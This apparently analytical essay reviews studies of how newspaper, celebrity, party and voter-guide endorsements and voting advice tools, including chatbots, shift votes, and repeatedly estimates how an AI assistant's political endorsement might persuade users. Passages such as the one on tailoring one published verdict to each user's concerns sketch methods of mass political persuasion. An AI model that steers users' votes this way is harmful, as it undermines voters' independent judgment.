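Newspapers may endorse candidates who would have done well anyway. *The Influence of Biased Local Newspaper Endorsements* (2023) accounts for this by comparing counties within the same state. In an election for governor or senator, voters in all the counties choose between the same candidates but read different local papers. Credible endorsements raised the endorsed candidate's vote share by about 1.3 percentage points. Candidate quality explained about three-quarters of the raw correlation between endorsements and election results, so simply comparing endorsed and unendorsed candidates would greatly exaggerate the effect.

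The 1.3 points measure the effect on a county's vote shares, which include votes from people who never saw the paper. If half of a county's voters read it, the effect among readers would be about 2.6 points, close to Knight and Chiang's estimates for the more surprising endorsements. According to the same study, endorsements changed the winner in only a few very close races, almost always in favor of the better candidate.

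### The British papers that switched to Labour

British research has produced much larger estimates. On the second day of the 1997 election campaign, the *Sun*, the country's biggest-selling newspaper, endorsed Tony Blair's Labour Party on its front page. It had stridently supported the Conservatives until then. Three smaller papers, the *Daily Star*, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*, also endorsed Labour after endorsing no party in 1992.

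Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media*, used a survey that interviewed the same people four times between 1992 and 1996 and again after the 1997 election. It included 211 voters who were reading one of the four papers before the switch, 159 of whom read the *Sun*, and 1,382 who read another paper or none. Labour's share of the vote rose from 38.9% to 58.3% among readers of the switching papers, and from 32.2% to 43.0% among everyone else. The readers' gain was 8.6 points larger.

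Readers of the four papers were more working class than other voters and knew less about politics. Ladd and Lenz therefore adjusted for more than twenty characteristics, and in some analyses compared each reader only with non-readers who had the same voting history and party loyalties. Their estimates range from 8.6 to 14.0 points for all readers, and from 12.7 to 25.7 points for the 102 habitual readers, who named one of the papers in every interview before the switch. These estimates are the source of the often-quoted claim that the papers persuaded 10% to 25% of their readers.

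The top of that range, 25.7 points, is a poor guide to the number of votes because it is the predicted effect on a typical habitual reader who had voted Conservative in 1992, and its margin of error is about 18 points in either direction. The broader estimates are 8.6 to 10.9 points for all readers and 12.7 to 17.9 for habitual readers. For *Sun* readers alone, the simple comparison gives 6.2 points, just short of statistical significance.

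Ladd and Lenz also checked whether readers of these papers would have swung to Labour anyway. They found that 120 people who had once read one of the four papers but had stopped by 1996 were no more likely to swing to Labour than other non-readers. The gap in Labour support between current readers and non-readers was also the same in 1996 as in 1992, so readers' extra movement toward Labour came later. Some of it could still have happened after the 1996 interview but before the papers endorsed Labour.

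*'It's The Sun Wot Won It'* (Reeves, McKee and Stuckler, 2015) compared *Sun* readers with other people when the newspaper endorsed Labour in 1997 and when it returned to the Conservatives in 2010. It associates the first switch with about 525,000 extra votes for Labour and the second with about 550,000 for the Conservatives, each about 2% of the popular vote. The extra votes were too few to change the result in 1997 but may have affected the result in 2010.

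The vote total agrees fairly well with the lower estimate for *Sun* readers. The *Sun* sold about 3.8 million copies a day in 1997, and Sprick Schuster's *The Persuasive Power of the Fourth Estate* describes 1.75 to 2.5 readers per copy as a standard range. If that range applied to the *Sun*, 525,000 votes would be between 5% and 8% of its readers.

### Why the British effect was larger

Chance may explain part of the gap between the British and American results. The British estimate is 8.6 points, with a margin of error from about 2.7 to 14.5 points, which overlaps with the range for the *Denver Post*.

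The surprise of seeing the *Sun* support Labour must have helped, but it probably doesn't explain the whole effect. On Knight and Chiang's scale, an effect of 8.6 points would mean that readers had given the endorsement only about a 1 in 250 chance. If British readers responded as strongly as the American moderates did, a chance of about 1 in 9 would be enough. Such a strong response is plausible because many voters were already leaving the Conservatives in 1997. Labour gained almost 11 points even among people who read none of the four papers, so an endorsement could have persuaded voters who were already close to switching.

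Slanted coverage is the other main explanation. The *Sun* praised Blair's leadership and attacked the prime minister, John Major, throughout the campaign, and on election day it filled its front page with a picture of Blair. Ladd and Lenz say they cannot separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the coverage. American papers kept editorials more separate from news, but researchers have found that these papers also tended to give more favourable coverage to the Senate candidates they endorsed.

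Pippa Norris and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between reading the *Sun* and changing one's vote in 1997, but they first interviewed people two to four weeks into the six-week campaign. Ladd and Lenz argue that the study therefore missed any persuasion that happened before those interviews. If so, the endorsement and the first weeks of coverage caused most of the persuasion, and the later weeks added too little to detect.

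### Endorsements without favourable coverage

The 1968 American presidential election comes closer to separating endorsements from news coverage. Richard Nixon received 757 newspaper endorsements and his opponent, Hubert Humphrey, received 154. Yet one analysis found that 48% of statements about Nixon in the news were negative and 41% were positive, while Humphrey's coverage was more positive than negative.

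In *Did Newspaper Endorsements Affect the Outcome of the 1968 Election?*, Sprick Schuster and Collins (2025) used a survey that asked people which paper they read and how they had voted in 1964 and 1968. Many papers that had not endorsed the Republican in 1964 endorsed Nixon in 1968. This shift made readers of those papers 8.62 percentage points more likely to vote for him. Nixon won the popular vote by only 0.7 points, and Sprick Schuster and Collins calculate that he would have lost his majority in the Electoral College if the endorsements had been evenly divided.

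They caution that they measured the effect of reading a newspaper that endorsed Nixon, not of reading the endorsement itself. News coverage was generally less favorable to Nixon than to Humphrey, so slanted reporting is a less likely explanation here than in Britain. Another weakness is that people had to remember how they had voted four years earlier.

Sprick Schuster also studied five elections between 1960 and 1980, comparing people interviewed shortly before their paper's endorsement with people interviewed shortly after. Support for the endorsed candidate was 19.9 points higher in the second group. This probably overstates the effect on votes, because part of the increase came from undecided readers making up their minds, and the estimates by party are erratic, with an effect of about 30 points for Republican endorsements and a small, statistically insignificant one for Democratic endorsements.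 Averaged over everyone interviewed after an endorsement, the effect was 7.4 points, and it had fallen significantly by the fourth week. Half of the endorsements appeared within about 16 days of the election, so many people voted before the effect had faded.

Mid-century local papers had politically mixed audiences, which may be why their endorsements moved more people than those of 2000 and 2004. Among readers of papers that endorsed a Republican, only 44% already intended to vote for him. Endorsements had a large effect where fewer readers than usual already supported the endorsed candidate, and no detectable effect elsewhere. An AI assistant with users in both parties would be more like those papers in this respect than like a modern paper whose readers mostly agree with it.

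### The effect of years of coverage

Sustained coverage can change readers' underlying political preferences, which an endorsement apparently does not. Many people in Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, stopped buying the *Sun* after its reporting of the 1989 Hillsborough football stadium disaster. The paper strongly opposed the European Union. Foos and Bischof, in *Tabloid media campaigns and public opinion*, compared attitudes there with those in other northern English counties over three decades and found that the boycott made people more favourable to the EU. In contrast, Reeves and colleagues found that when the *Sun* switched its endorsement between parties, it changed which party readers supported but not their underlying political preferences.

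Partisan coverage also has higher persuasion rates than the American endorsements. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the rate at 11.6% for Fox News and about 20% for a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, compared with 2.0% for the *New York Times* endorsement of Gore and 6.5% for the *Denver Post* endorsement. The comparison is rough, since an earlier calculation from the same *Washington Post* experiment gave about 11%. A single public verdict from an AI system is more like an endorsement, but an assistant that favoured one side in its answers for years would be more like partisan coverage.

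### Whether newspaper endorsements still matter

Fewer newspapers now endorse presidential candidates. Among the 100 largest American papers, 90 did so in 2008 and 76 in 2012, according to Casas and colleagues. The *Washington Post* stopped in 2024, and many of its subscribers cancelled in protest.

Lopsided endorsements have also failed to decide elections. Donald Trump received far fewer newspaper endorsements than his opponents in 2016 and 2020, but still won the presidency in 2016 (Turvill, 2020, *US election newspaper endorsements*). In Britain in 2017, the Conservatives lost their majority despite the support of the *Sun* and other right-wing papers (UK Election Analysis). These results show that other influences can easily outweigh a shift of a few points among newspaper readers. They do not show that the endorsements had no effect, because the endorsed candidates might have done even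 worse without them.

Falling readership reduces an endorsement's reach, but it does not necessarily reduce the persuasion rate among the remaining readers. In 1968, about half of voters said their newspaper had favoured a candidate, and nearly 90% of them were right. Few newspapers today could expect such a large share of voters to know whom they endorsed, though a leading AI company might. The studies of presidential endorsements described above cover no election after 2012, so the persuasion rate of a newspaper endorsement today is uncertain.

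### The range of effects on readers

The table puts the main estimates on a common scale. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated the persuasion rates for the *New York Times* and the *Denver Post*. The other rates are approximate, calculated by applying the same formula to the effects on readers.

| Study and endorsement | Effect on readers (points) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Chiang: *New York Times* for Gore, 2000 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
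| Knight and Chiang: average endorsement, 2000 and 2004 | 1.1, not significant | 2% to 3% |
| Knight and Chiang: *Denver Post* for Gore, 2000 | 3.1 | 6.5% |
| Ladd and Lenz: *Sun* readers, 1997 | 6.2, not significant | about 12% |
| Sprick Schuster: average after an endorsement, 1960 to 1980 | 7.4 | about 14% |
| Sprick Schuster and Collins: papers moving to Nixon, 1968 | 8.6 | about 13% |
| Ladd and Lenz: readers of all four switching papers, 1997 | 8.6 to 10.9 | 17% to 21% |

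These rates count every regular reader as reached, including those who never saw the endorsement, so applying them to an AI system should mean counting all its regular users. Even the rates of 2% to 6.5% may be too high for people who only see a headline about the system's choice, because they have less contact with the source than a newspaper's regular readers do. The British rates are a better comparison for people who use the system every day and would encounter its preference repeatedly, unless they already expect it to favour that side.

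## What celebrity endorsements have done to votes

Newspaper endorsements mostly reach people who follow the news, but a celebrity's can reach fans who pay little attention to politics. Celebrities rarely know more about government than their fans do, so if their endorsements move votes, it is mainly because people like and trust them. The best-known estimate of such an effect is for talk-show host Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama over Hillary Clinton for the 2008 Democratic presidential nomination.

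### Oprah Winfrey and the 2008 primary

Winfrey endorsed Obama in May 2007, eight months before the first vote. Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, reasoned that if this helped him, he should have done better in places where she had more fans. They measured her following mainly by her magazine's circulation per adult in each county. They used 2005 figures so that nobody could have bought the magazine because of her support for Obama. They compared 2,610 counties, each with others in its own state, and adjusted for race, sex, age, education, income and other characteristics.

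Where circulation was 10% higher, Obama's vote share was about 0.34 percentage points higher in primary states. In caucus states, where people vote at local meetings, the difference was 0.63 points.

Garthwaite and Moore also measured how readily people acted on Winfrey's advice, using sales of the books she chose for her book club. *Anna Karenina* sold about 12,000 copies in the three months before she picked it and 643,000 in the three months after. Obama did better in the sales regions where her choices had increased book purchases the most. There were only 87 sales regions in total, too few to compare regions within the same state, so this evidence is weaker than the county results.

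Garthwaite and Moore use the magazine figures to estimate that the endorsement gave Obama 1,015,559 votes, with a 95% confidence interval from 423,123 to 1,596,995. That is about 3% of the votes cast in the states they studied, with a range of 1.3% to 4.8%. Obama led Clinton by 278,966 votes in those states, so even the low end of the interval exceeds his lead, although delegates rather than total votes decided the nomination. The 2008 draft of the study estimated the effect of 10% higher circulation at 0.2 points, according to CBS News' *A Million Votes For Obama*. Moore put less emphasis on the exact number of votes when he spoke to CBS News.

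A million votes is 6.3% of the magazine's 16 million readers. Garthwaite and Moore consider that share plausible because 23% of Democrats had told pollsters that Winfrey's support would make them more likely to vote for Obama. But most of those readers did not vote in the Democratic contest. Only about 18% of adults in primary states did, and at that rate 2.9 million readers would have voted. A million votes would be 35% of those voters, a far larger share than any newspaper has moved. If readers were twice as likely to vote as other adults, the central estimate of a million votes would be 18% of the readers who voted and the low estimate 7%, which is close to the newspaper results. Some of the votes must also have come from people who watched Winfrey's show but never read her magazine, so the low end of the range is easier to believe than the middle.

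### Other reasons for Obama's support among Winfrey's fans

Readers of Winfrey's magazine were more likely than other Americans to be women, black or college graduates. The adjustments account for these differences between counties, but two counties with the same census profile can still differ in taste. People who enjoyed Winfrey's optimism and her interest in personal stories might have liked Obama even without her endorsement.

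Obama may already have been more popular among Winfrey's fans before she endorsed him. Garthwaite and Moore could test this in only one earlier election, the 2004 Democratic primary for the Senate in Illinois. They found no sign that he did better where her magazine sold well, but the estimate is so imprecise that it cannot rule out a link several times as strong as the one in 2008. They also found that areas where the magazine had high circulation did not elect more liberal members of Congress or give Democrats more votes for the Senate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a county could prefer Obama to Clinton without being more liberal or Democratic than its neighbours.

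Other magazines provide a better test of whether women who read glossy magazines simply liked Obama. If they did, he should also have done well where *Self* and *People*, which had similar readers, were popular. He did worse where *Self* sold well, and adjusting for the two magazines raised the estimated effect of Winfrey's magazine by 60%. Sales of *Ebony*, whose readers were mostly black, had no significant link to his vote in primary states. Garthwaite and Moore conclude that the existing preferences of Winfrey's readers probably make the estimate too low. That is reasonable, but since adjusting for two magazines changed the estimate by 60%, adjusting for other missing factors could change it too.

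Garthwaite and Moore used campaign donations to compare the same counties before and after the endorsement. In the three months after it, the quarter of 299 of the largest counties with the highest circulation gained about 0.28 more Obama donors a week than the others. Donations to the Republicans John McCain and Mitt Romney showed no such pattern. The data cover only gifts of $200 or more, and the difference disappeared when Garthwaite and Moore split the counties into halves instead. Still, the result is good evidence that the endorsement had an effect, because permanent differences between counties cannot explain it.

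The turnout results are harder to interpret. Garthwaite and Moore estimate that Winfrey's endorsement brought about 2.2 million extra people to the polls, more than twice the votes it won for Obama, which implies that it also increased the votes for his opponents. They suggest that fans may have brought husbands and friends, or that Winfrey's involvement persuaded people that voting mattered. Her readers may also have found a contest between Clinton and Obama unusually interesting and would have voted in greater numbers even without the endorsement.

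### Primaries and general elections

A primary is a favourable setting for an endorser because all the candidates belong to the same party. A Democrat who switched from Clinton to Obama did not have to abandon her party or change her mind about health care. In terms of the earlier calculation, more voters are close to 50%, so a weak signal can tip them. Garthwaite and Moore doubt that a celebrity would have as much influence in a general election, where policy matters more. When Winfrey endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, Garthwaite told Northwestern University that the 2008 choice had been more about who the candidates were than about their policies.

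Two other circumstances helped Winfrey's endorsement in 2008. She had hosted a national television show since 1986 without endorsing a candidate, so voters did not associate her with a party. Her audience also seems to have leaned towards Clinton at first, so she had many people to persuade. Garthwaite and Moore describe their result as a likely upper bound for celebrities in general.

### Taylor Swift's effect on attention and registration

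The singer Taylor Swift endorsed two Democrats for Congress in Tennessee in October 2018, Joe Biden in 2020 and Harris in September 2024. Two of these endorsements included links to voter registration websites, which made data available unusually quickly. The 2018 figures below come from Fortune (2018) and The Day's *Taylor Swift's endorsement of Democrats causes spike in voter registrations*. The 2024 figures come from Berger's *Taylor Swift mobilizes 3x more voters than Biden with Harris endorsement* (2024) and MPR News (2024). The figure for 2023, when Swift urged people to register, comes from a CNN analysis carried by the television station KEYT.

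| Swift's post | Visitors to the website | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, for two Democrats | 155,940 in a day, against a usual 14,078 | 65,000 in a day through Vote.org |
| 2023, urging people to register | no figure | 35,252 in a day nationally, 23% more than a year earlier |
| 2024, for Harris | 405,999 in a day through her link | 52,000 in about a day and a half through Vote.org |

Swift clearly attracted attention, but how many people registered because of her is much less certain. Berger claims that her endorsement of Harris mobilised more than three times as many voters as Biden's, but this is based on visits to a website, and Biden's post had no link of its own. Many visitors may already have been registered. According to KEYT, even if every visitor in 2024 had registered and voted, they would have amounted to only about 0.2% of the 2020 turnout.

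Timing also makes the registration figures harder to interpret. A Vote.org spokesperson said the site gets a surge every October as deadlines approach, but called the one after Swift's post unprecedented (Roll Call, *Voter Registration Sees 'Taylor Swift Bump' After Star's Instagram Post*, 2018). In 2024 she posted just after the debate between Harris and Donald Trump, and more than 21,000 people in Colorado registered or updated their details over three days. Porter's *Presidential debate, Taylor Swift, Meta credited for surge in Colorado voter registrations* attributes this to all three. Registrations had already been surging since Harris replaced Biden in July, according to Hais and Winograd's *Sick of polls?* (2024). The 2023 comparison with the previous year is less affected by timing, and it implies only about 6,600 additional registrations nationwide.

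Newly mobilised voters also add less to a candidate's margin than their number, because some of them vote for the opponent. Berger reports that about 55% of Swift's fans call themselves Democrats and the rest are independents or Republicans. If 1,000 newly mobilised fans all voted and split 60 to 40 in favour of Harris, her margin would grow by 200 votes. Persuading 1,000 Trump voters to switch to Harris would increase it by 2,000.

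### Turnout and vote choice in 2024

The Swift registration figures don't show whether people voted or whom they chose. Several experiments address those questions, but they measure people's intentions rather than their actions.

Three political scientists, Allyson Shortle, Brooklyn Walker and Mark Harvey, surveyed over 1,000 people a few weeks before Swift endorsed Harris and described the results in The Hill's *Study shows Taylor Swift's endorsement may turn off voters Harris needs*. Half the participants saw a picture of Swift with a plain appeal to vote, and half saw the same picture with an appeal to vote for Democrats. Among undecided fans, the average intention to vote was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the plain appeal and 0.40 after the partisan one. Fans who had already chosen a candidate did not respond differently to the two appeals. Undecided fans must have been a small part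 of the sample. Because nobody saw the picture without an appeal, the gap could mean that the partisan message put people off, that the plain one encouraged them, or both.

*Taylor Swift's political endorsement* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which David Jackson and two colleagues asked 770 students whether parents and teachers should have an equal say in choosing books for school libraries, and told some of them that Swift thought so. Among those who heard her view, 39.9% disagreed, compared with 46.9% of the others, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance. But agreement was almost the same in both groups, at 36.8% and 35.8%, because Swift's name mainly made people neutral. In an election, moving someone from opposition to indifference might take a vote from the opponent without adding one for the endorsed candidate.

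*Celebrity Political Endorsements* reports a larger test by Grow Progress, a company that sells message testing to campaigns. The company randomly assigned 4,023 adults to watch either an unrelated video or one of nine endorsements of Harris or Trump by celebrities such as Bruce Springsteen and Hulk Hogan. None of the nine endorsements had a measurable effect on vote choice overall. But with about 400 people in each group, the test could easily have missed an effect of 3 points, which would be large in a presidential election. The company also found effects of up to 11 points in some subgroups, but with nine videos and many subgroups, chance could easily produce some apparent effects.

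Opinion polls add little evidence about how endorsements affect votes, because people are poor judges of what would change their vote. In a January 2024 poll, 18% of voters said Taylor Swift's endorsement would make them more likely to support a candidate and 17% said less likely, according to Gigafact (2024). Someone already planning to vote for Biden could truthfully answer "more likely", and someone already committed to Trump could answer "less likely", without either changing their vote.

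The best recent field experiment concerns people who are famous only online. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. To make sure people watched, the researchers paid one group $20 for each quiz they passed about the videos. People assigned to mainly political creators became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Harris than a comparison group that followed non-political creators. Part of the difference arose because the comparison group moved to the right. The researchers also checked voting records and found no effect on registration or turnout.

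This is persuasion without mobilisation, the reverse of what people usually credit Swift with. It also resulted from months of videos rather than an endorsement, and only about 9% of the political creators' videos advocated for a Democratic candidate. No study appears to have compared actual votes in 2024 between places where Swift had more and fewer fans, as Garthwaite and Moore did for Winfrey.

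Such a study would also be difficult because liking Swift has become political. Laurel Elder and colleagues, who describe their research in Fortune (2026), found that Americans' feelings about her are now divided by party and gender. Places with many of her fans would probably have favoured Harris anyway, and she would have had fewer fans there to persuade.

### Attachment, expertise and novelty in an AI endorser

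Fans often feel that they know a celebrity personally, and this attachment seems to make them easier to persuade. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, creators had the most effect on people who felt most connected to them and trusted them most. Creators who rarely discussed politics also seem to have had more influence per political video than those who discussed it constantly. Some people feel attached to a chatbot, but many treat it as a tool and so have less reason to vote out of loyalty to it. But an assistant that had spent years helping with recipes and tax forms would resemble the mostly apolitical creators when it first took a political side.

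An AI system has an advantage over a celebrity in expertise. Winfrey could vouch for Obama's character, but few people would have consulted her about his tax plan, whereas many users already ask chatbots about such policies. The advantage may come more from the information an AI system provides than from its endorsement. In ten experiments on COVID-19 with 85,191 participants, endorsements divided people by party, backfired or did nothing (Baxter-King, 2025). When facts and arguments worked, they moved supporters of both parties in the same direction by similar amounts.

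An AI system's endorsement would most resemble Winfrey's in 2007 in its novelty. Swift's support for Harris surprised few people because she had endorsed Biden four years earlier, as the Survey Center on American Life noted in *What Taylor Swift's Endorsement Tells Us About the Youth Gender Gap* (2024). A leading AI system that had always declined to choose would have no such record, so its first endorsement would carry more information than later ones for the same party, which users would come to expect.

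## Endorsements by institutions and voting advice tools

Winfrey and the *Sun* each backed one side in one contest. Parties, unions and campaign groups often send voters a list of recommendations for the whole ballot. An AI assistant could give a similar list to a user who asked about every race, including those she had never heard of.

### A party's choice among its own candidates

In 2012 California began holding a single primary in which candidates of all parties compete and the top two advance to the general election. Both major parties set up a system of endorsements before the primary to keep their supporters from splitting their votes. In *Kingmakers or Cheerleaders?*, Kousser, Lucas and Masket (2015) measured the effect of the Democratic Party's endorsements in two ways.

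In the first experiment, 1,000 registered voters chose between two imaginary Democrats and a Republican running for the state Assembly. One Democrat, Greg Johnson, had a traditional background, and the other, Sam Guthrie, was closer to business. A random third learned that the party had endorsed Johnson, another third that it had endorsed Guthrie, and the rest heard of no endorsement. Johnson won 30.7% without the endorsement and 39.3% with it, a persuasion rate of about 12%. Guthrie's support rose only from 18.3% to 21.0%, an increase that could be due to chance.

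This comparison separates the effect of an endorsement from the effect of the reasons for it, which the newspaper studies could not do. Oddly, almost all of Johnson's gain came from the Republican, who fell from 51.0% to 42.9%, and hardly any from Guthrie. A Democratic endorsement gives Republican voters little reason to switch, so chance may explain part of this result. But the estimated effect was about ten points after adjusting for each voter's party and other characteristics. It was 15 points among strong Democrats, nine among independents and three among Republicans.

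In the real primary of June 2012, Kousser and colleagues found that candidates with the party's endorsement took an average of 86% of the Democratic vote in their districts, and those without it took 32%. Most of that gap arose because party activists endorse strong candidates. To remove this bias, the researchers obtained the activists' internal votes and compared candidates who narrowly won the endorsement with those who narrowly missed it. Their main estimate of the effect is 15 points, but it is based on 17 candidates and has an error range of about −7 to 37. Versions of the analysis that exclude unopposed candidates or unusual results give estimates of 1 to 13 points. The endorsement probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

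The estimate also covers whatever followed from the endorsement, such as the candidate's own advertising of it. Extra donations were apparently not part of this, since endorsed candidates did not clearly raise more money afterwards. Even a small effect could matter in a close race. In one congressional race, Lori Saldaña won 59.5% of the activists' vote, just short of the 60% she needed for the endorsement, and then missed second place in the primary by half a percentage point.

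Causal evidence of this kind is scarce for trade unions and bar associations. Kousser and colleagues cite an estimate that the main American union federation's support gained Walter Mondale six points in Iowa's 1984 Democratic caucuses, but union members may have preferred him anyway. They also cite research showing that a group's endorsement attracted people who liked the group and repelled those who opposed it. An organisation that people do not think of as political has more to lose, as the science journal *Nature* found after endorsing Joe Biden.

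### Mailed guides to ballot measures

Oregon's 2008 ballot had twelve measures, on subjects from teachers' pay to prison sentences. A campaign group called Defend Oregon mailed most households in the state at least one guide that recommended how to vote on them. Rogers and Middleton (2012), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, worked with the group to test the effect. From 700 small and medium-sized voting precincts with 320,921 voters, they randomly chose 500 to get the guides and 200 to get none. Because each precinct reports its own results, they could count actual votes instead of relying on what people said.

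The guides shifted the margin in the intended direction on ten of the twelve measures, by 2.5 to 6 percentage points, so vote shares moved by about half as much. The guides had no effect on turnout and almost none on how many voters skipped the measures, so they worked by changing how people voted.

Two of the measures would probably have passed without the campaign. One, which set minimum prison sentences for theft and drug crimes, lost by about 2 points after the guides cut its margin by 5 or 6. The other, which restricted political spending of money collected with public resources, lost by 1 point after a similar cut. This conclusion assumes that the guides worked equally well in large precincts, which the experiment left out. Within the experiment, the effect did not depend on precinct size.

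The second measure can be used to estimate a rough persuasion rate. A 5-point change in margin means that about 2.5% of voters switched from yes to no. The group had targeted about 85% of households with a registered voter, and nearly half of all voters would otherwise have voted yes. The guides therefore persuaded roughly 6% of the would-be yes voters who were sent one, including those who threw it away unread. That is close to the rate for the *Denver Post*.

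Defend Oregon also tailored its reasons to its readers. Households that looked conservative in commercial data got a guide about government waste and taxes, moderate ones got a guide that looked especially even-handed, and progressive ones got a guide that named the group's well-known progressive partners. The recommended vote on any measure was the same in every version. An AI company could take this further by publishing one verdict for everyone and having its assistant explain it in terms of each user's concerns.

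Voter guides may have had an unusually good chance of influencing votes in Oregon, for two reasons. Most of the guides looked non-political, so readers had little reason to discount them, whereas everyone would know which company had made an AI assistant. Oregonians also vote by post, and Rogers and Middleton suggest that many filled in their ballots with the guide beside them. Voters anywhere could consult an assistant on their phones in the same way.

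### Races without a party label

The studies so far fit the expectation that an endorsement moves more votes when voters know little and see no party label. The average newspaper endorsement for president in 2000 and 2004 moved readers by about 1 point. The Democratic Party's endorsement moved voters by 8 to 10 points in an experiment where the party label could not help them choose between Johnson and Guthrie. In Oregon, guides from a little-known group moved precinct-wide vote shares on ten measures by 1 to 3 points, counting people who never read the guides.

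The comparison is loose because the sources, the audiences and the definitions of reach all differ. None of these studies gave voters the same endorsement in similar races with and without party labels, which would be a stricter test. Endorsements also don't always have a large effect when voters know little about an issue. The two Oregon measures that the guides did not shift votes on were technical changes to election rules. Each passed with over 70% of the vote, and only about a fifth of the targeted households received a guide that mentioned them.

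Rogers and Middleton calculate that Defend Oregon spent $1.84 for each vote it added to the margin on a measure. In the same state and year, a campaign to correct voters' beliefs about a Senate candidate's position on abortion spent $40 per vote. Most of the difference arose because each Defend Oregon guide covered twelve contests. If the guides had influenced only one measure, the cost would have been about $22 per vote. An assistant that advised on the whole ballot would have the same economy of scale. Users would be most likely to follow its advice on contests near the bottom, where they have no opinion of their own.

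Voters who know the least may also be the least likely to hear an endorsement. Newspapers and mailed guides reach them only by chance, but an assistant can answer their questions when they see an unfamiliar name on the ballot.

### How a voting advice application finds a match

A voting advice application matches a voter's answers to policy questions with the positions of parties or candidates. The first, the Dutch StemWijzer, began as a paper questionnaire in the late 1980s. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues report in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that more than half of voters used such applications before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden.

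A common method is to add up the gaps between the voter's answers and each candidate's positions. Suppose the tenant in the mayoral race rates three proposals from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Proposal | Tenant | Ruiz | Hale | Gap to Ruiz | Gap to Hale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit rent increases | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cut property taxes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Build a tram line | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
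| Total | | | | 3 | 5 |

The tool ranks Ruiz first because her total gap is smaller. Many tools convert the total into a score from −100 for complete disagreement to 100 for complete agreement. The largest possible gap here is 12, so Ruiz scores 50 and Hale about 17.

The designer's choices can reverse this result without anyone lying. If the tool left out the question on rents, the totals would be 3 for Ruiz and 1 for Hale, and the tenant would get the opposite advice. The same would happen if the tool let her weight the issues and she gave the tram line triple weight, making the totals 7 for Ruiz and 5 for Hale. *A Global Voting Advice Application for the US Election* notes that the wording and selection of statements can affect the results. These tools usually publish their questions and method, so critics can check them.

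### Whether voters follow the advice

Early research suggested that voting advice had large effects. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. Most of these studies only compared users with non-users, or compared users before and after they used the tool. The results are odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome among users divided by the odds among non-users, so 1 means no difference.

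| Outcome | All studies | Randomised studies only |
|---|---|---|
| Voting at all | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
| Changing party | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

If 20% of non-users change party, an odds ratio of 1.44 implies that about 26% of users do, and a ratio of 1.04 implies about 21%. Most of the apparent effect disappears when researchers randomly choose whom to ask to use the tool. People who seek out a voting quiz are more interested in politics and perhaps already thinking of switching.

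Germann and colleagues argue that the randomised studies, by contrast, underestimated the tools' effect. Many participants ignored their assignment. In one Swiss trial, 83% of the people encouraged to use a tool did so, but so did 69% of the others. The trials also counted how many people changed party, although good advice can also persuade a wavering voter to stay with her party. The relevant measure is whether people move towards the party that the tool recommends, but most of the trials had no record of the recommendations.

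Their own trial, with more than 3,000 British voters before the 2024 general election, fixed both problems. Half had to complete a voting advice application before they could finish a paid survey. The others answered the same 25 policy questions but never saw their match, so the researchers knew what advice each would have received.

Immediately afterwards, the tool raised the share of people intending to vote for their top-ranked party by 3.7 percentage points. The effect was still 3 points after three days, but only 1.6 points in the votes people reported after the election, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all of the effect came from voters who had been undecided beforehand. Among them, the tool raised the vote for the top-ranked party by 6.7 points. It had practically no effect on voters who had already decided, and it did not increase turnout.

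Britain's electoral system may have held these numbers down, because supporters of small parties often vote tactically for a larger one. When Germann and colleagues replaced tactical votes with the party those voters preferred, the average effect almost doubled to 3 points. But paid participants may have been more attentive than ordinary users are. In a parallel experiment with about 29,000 people who had found the public version themselves, rated willingness to vote for the top-ranked party rose only half as much as it did among paid participants.

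The researchers also reran their analysis in the old way, counting only whether people changed party, and found no effect. This partly reconciles the two sets of results. Voting advice moves some people, but in different directions, so a measure that leaves out direction doesn't detect the effect.

The effects also cancel out in elections. Swiss cantons introduced a tool called smartvote at different times, and *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) used this to compare real results before and after. Voters more often split their ballots between parties, but no party seemed to benefit.

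### Chatbots as voting advisers

Chatbots can also give voting advice. In *Chatbot voting advice applications inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters* (2025), the political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues tested such a chatbot in three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who belonged to no party. The chatbot asked about each person's priorities and answered from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Macdonald (2026) reports that participants' knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and by about 4 points on others. The chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote.

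These were young people without a party, and the British results would suggest that such voters are easy to move. Sevi thinks the polarised climate of 2024 may have put them off both parties. The design may also have mattered. Her team deliberately made the chatbot neutral, so it explained the parties' positions without trying to persuade anyone, while the British tool put one party at the top of a list. If this difference explains the results, a recommendation itself influences voters, beyond the effect of the information that supports it. No experiment has yet compared the two directly.

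General-purpose chatbots were not built to give voting advice, but they will often do so when a user insists. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) examined the advice that Google's Gemini 3 Flash would give to 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. A survey had recorded each voter's views on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. Atkinson and Saproza gave the model these answers in files of 20 people and asked which party each person should vote for. They compared its choices with those of an expert model, a weighted version of the gap calculation above that takes the parties' positions from a survey of political scientists.

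Gemini and the expert model chose the same party for just under 70% of voters. Gemini's choice was closer to voters' views on the three issues than the party they had voted for in just over half of cases, and further away in about 12%. The improvement was largest among people with little education or interest in politics, who rarely use traditional voting advice applications.

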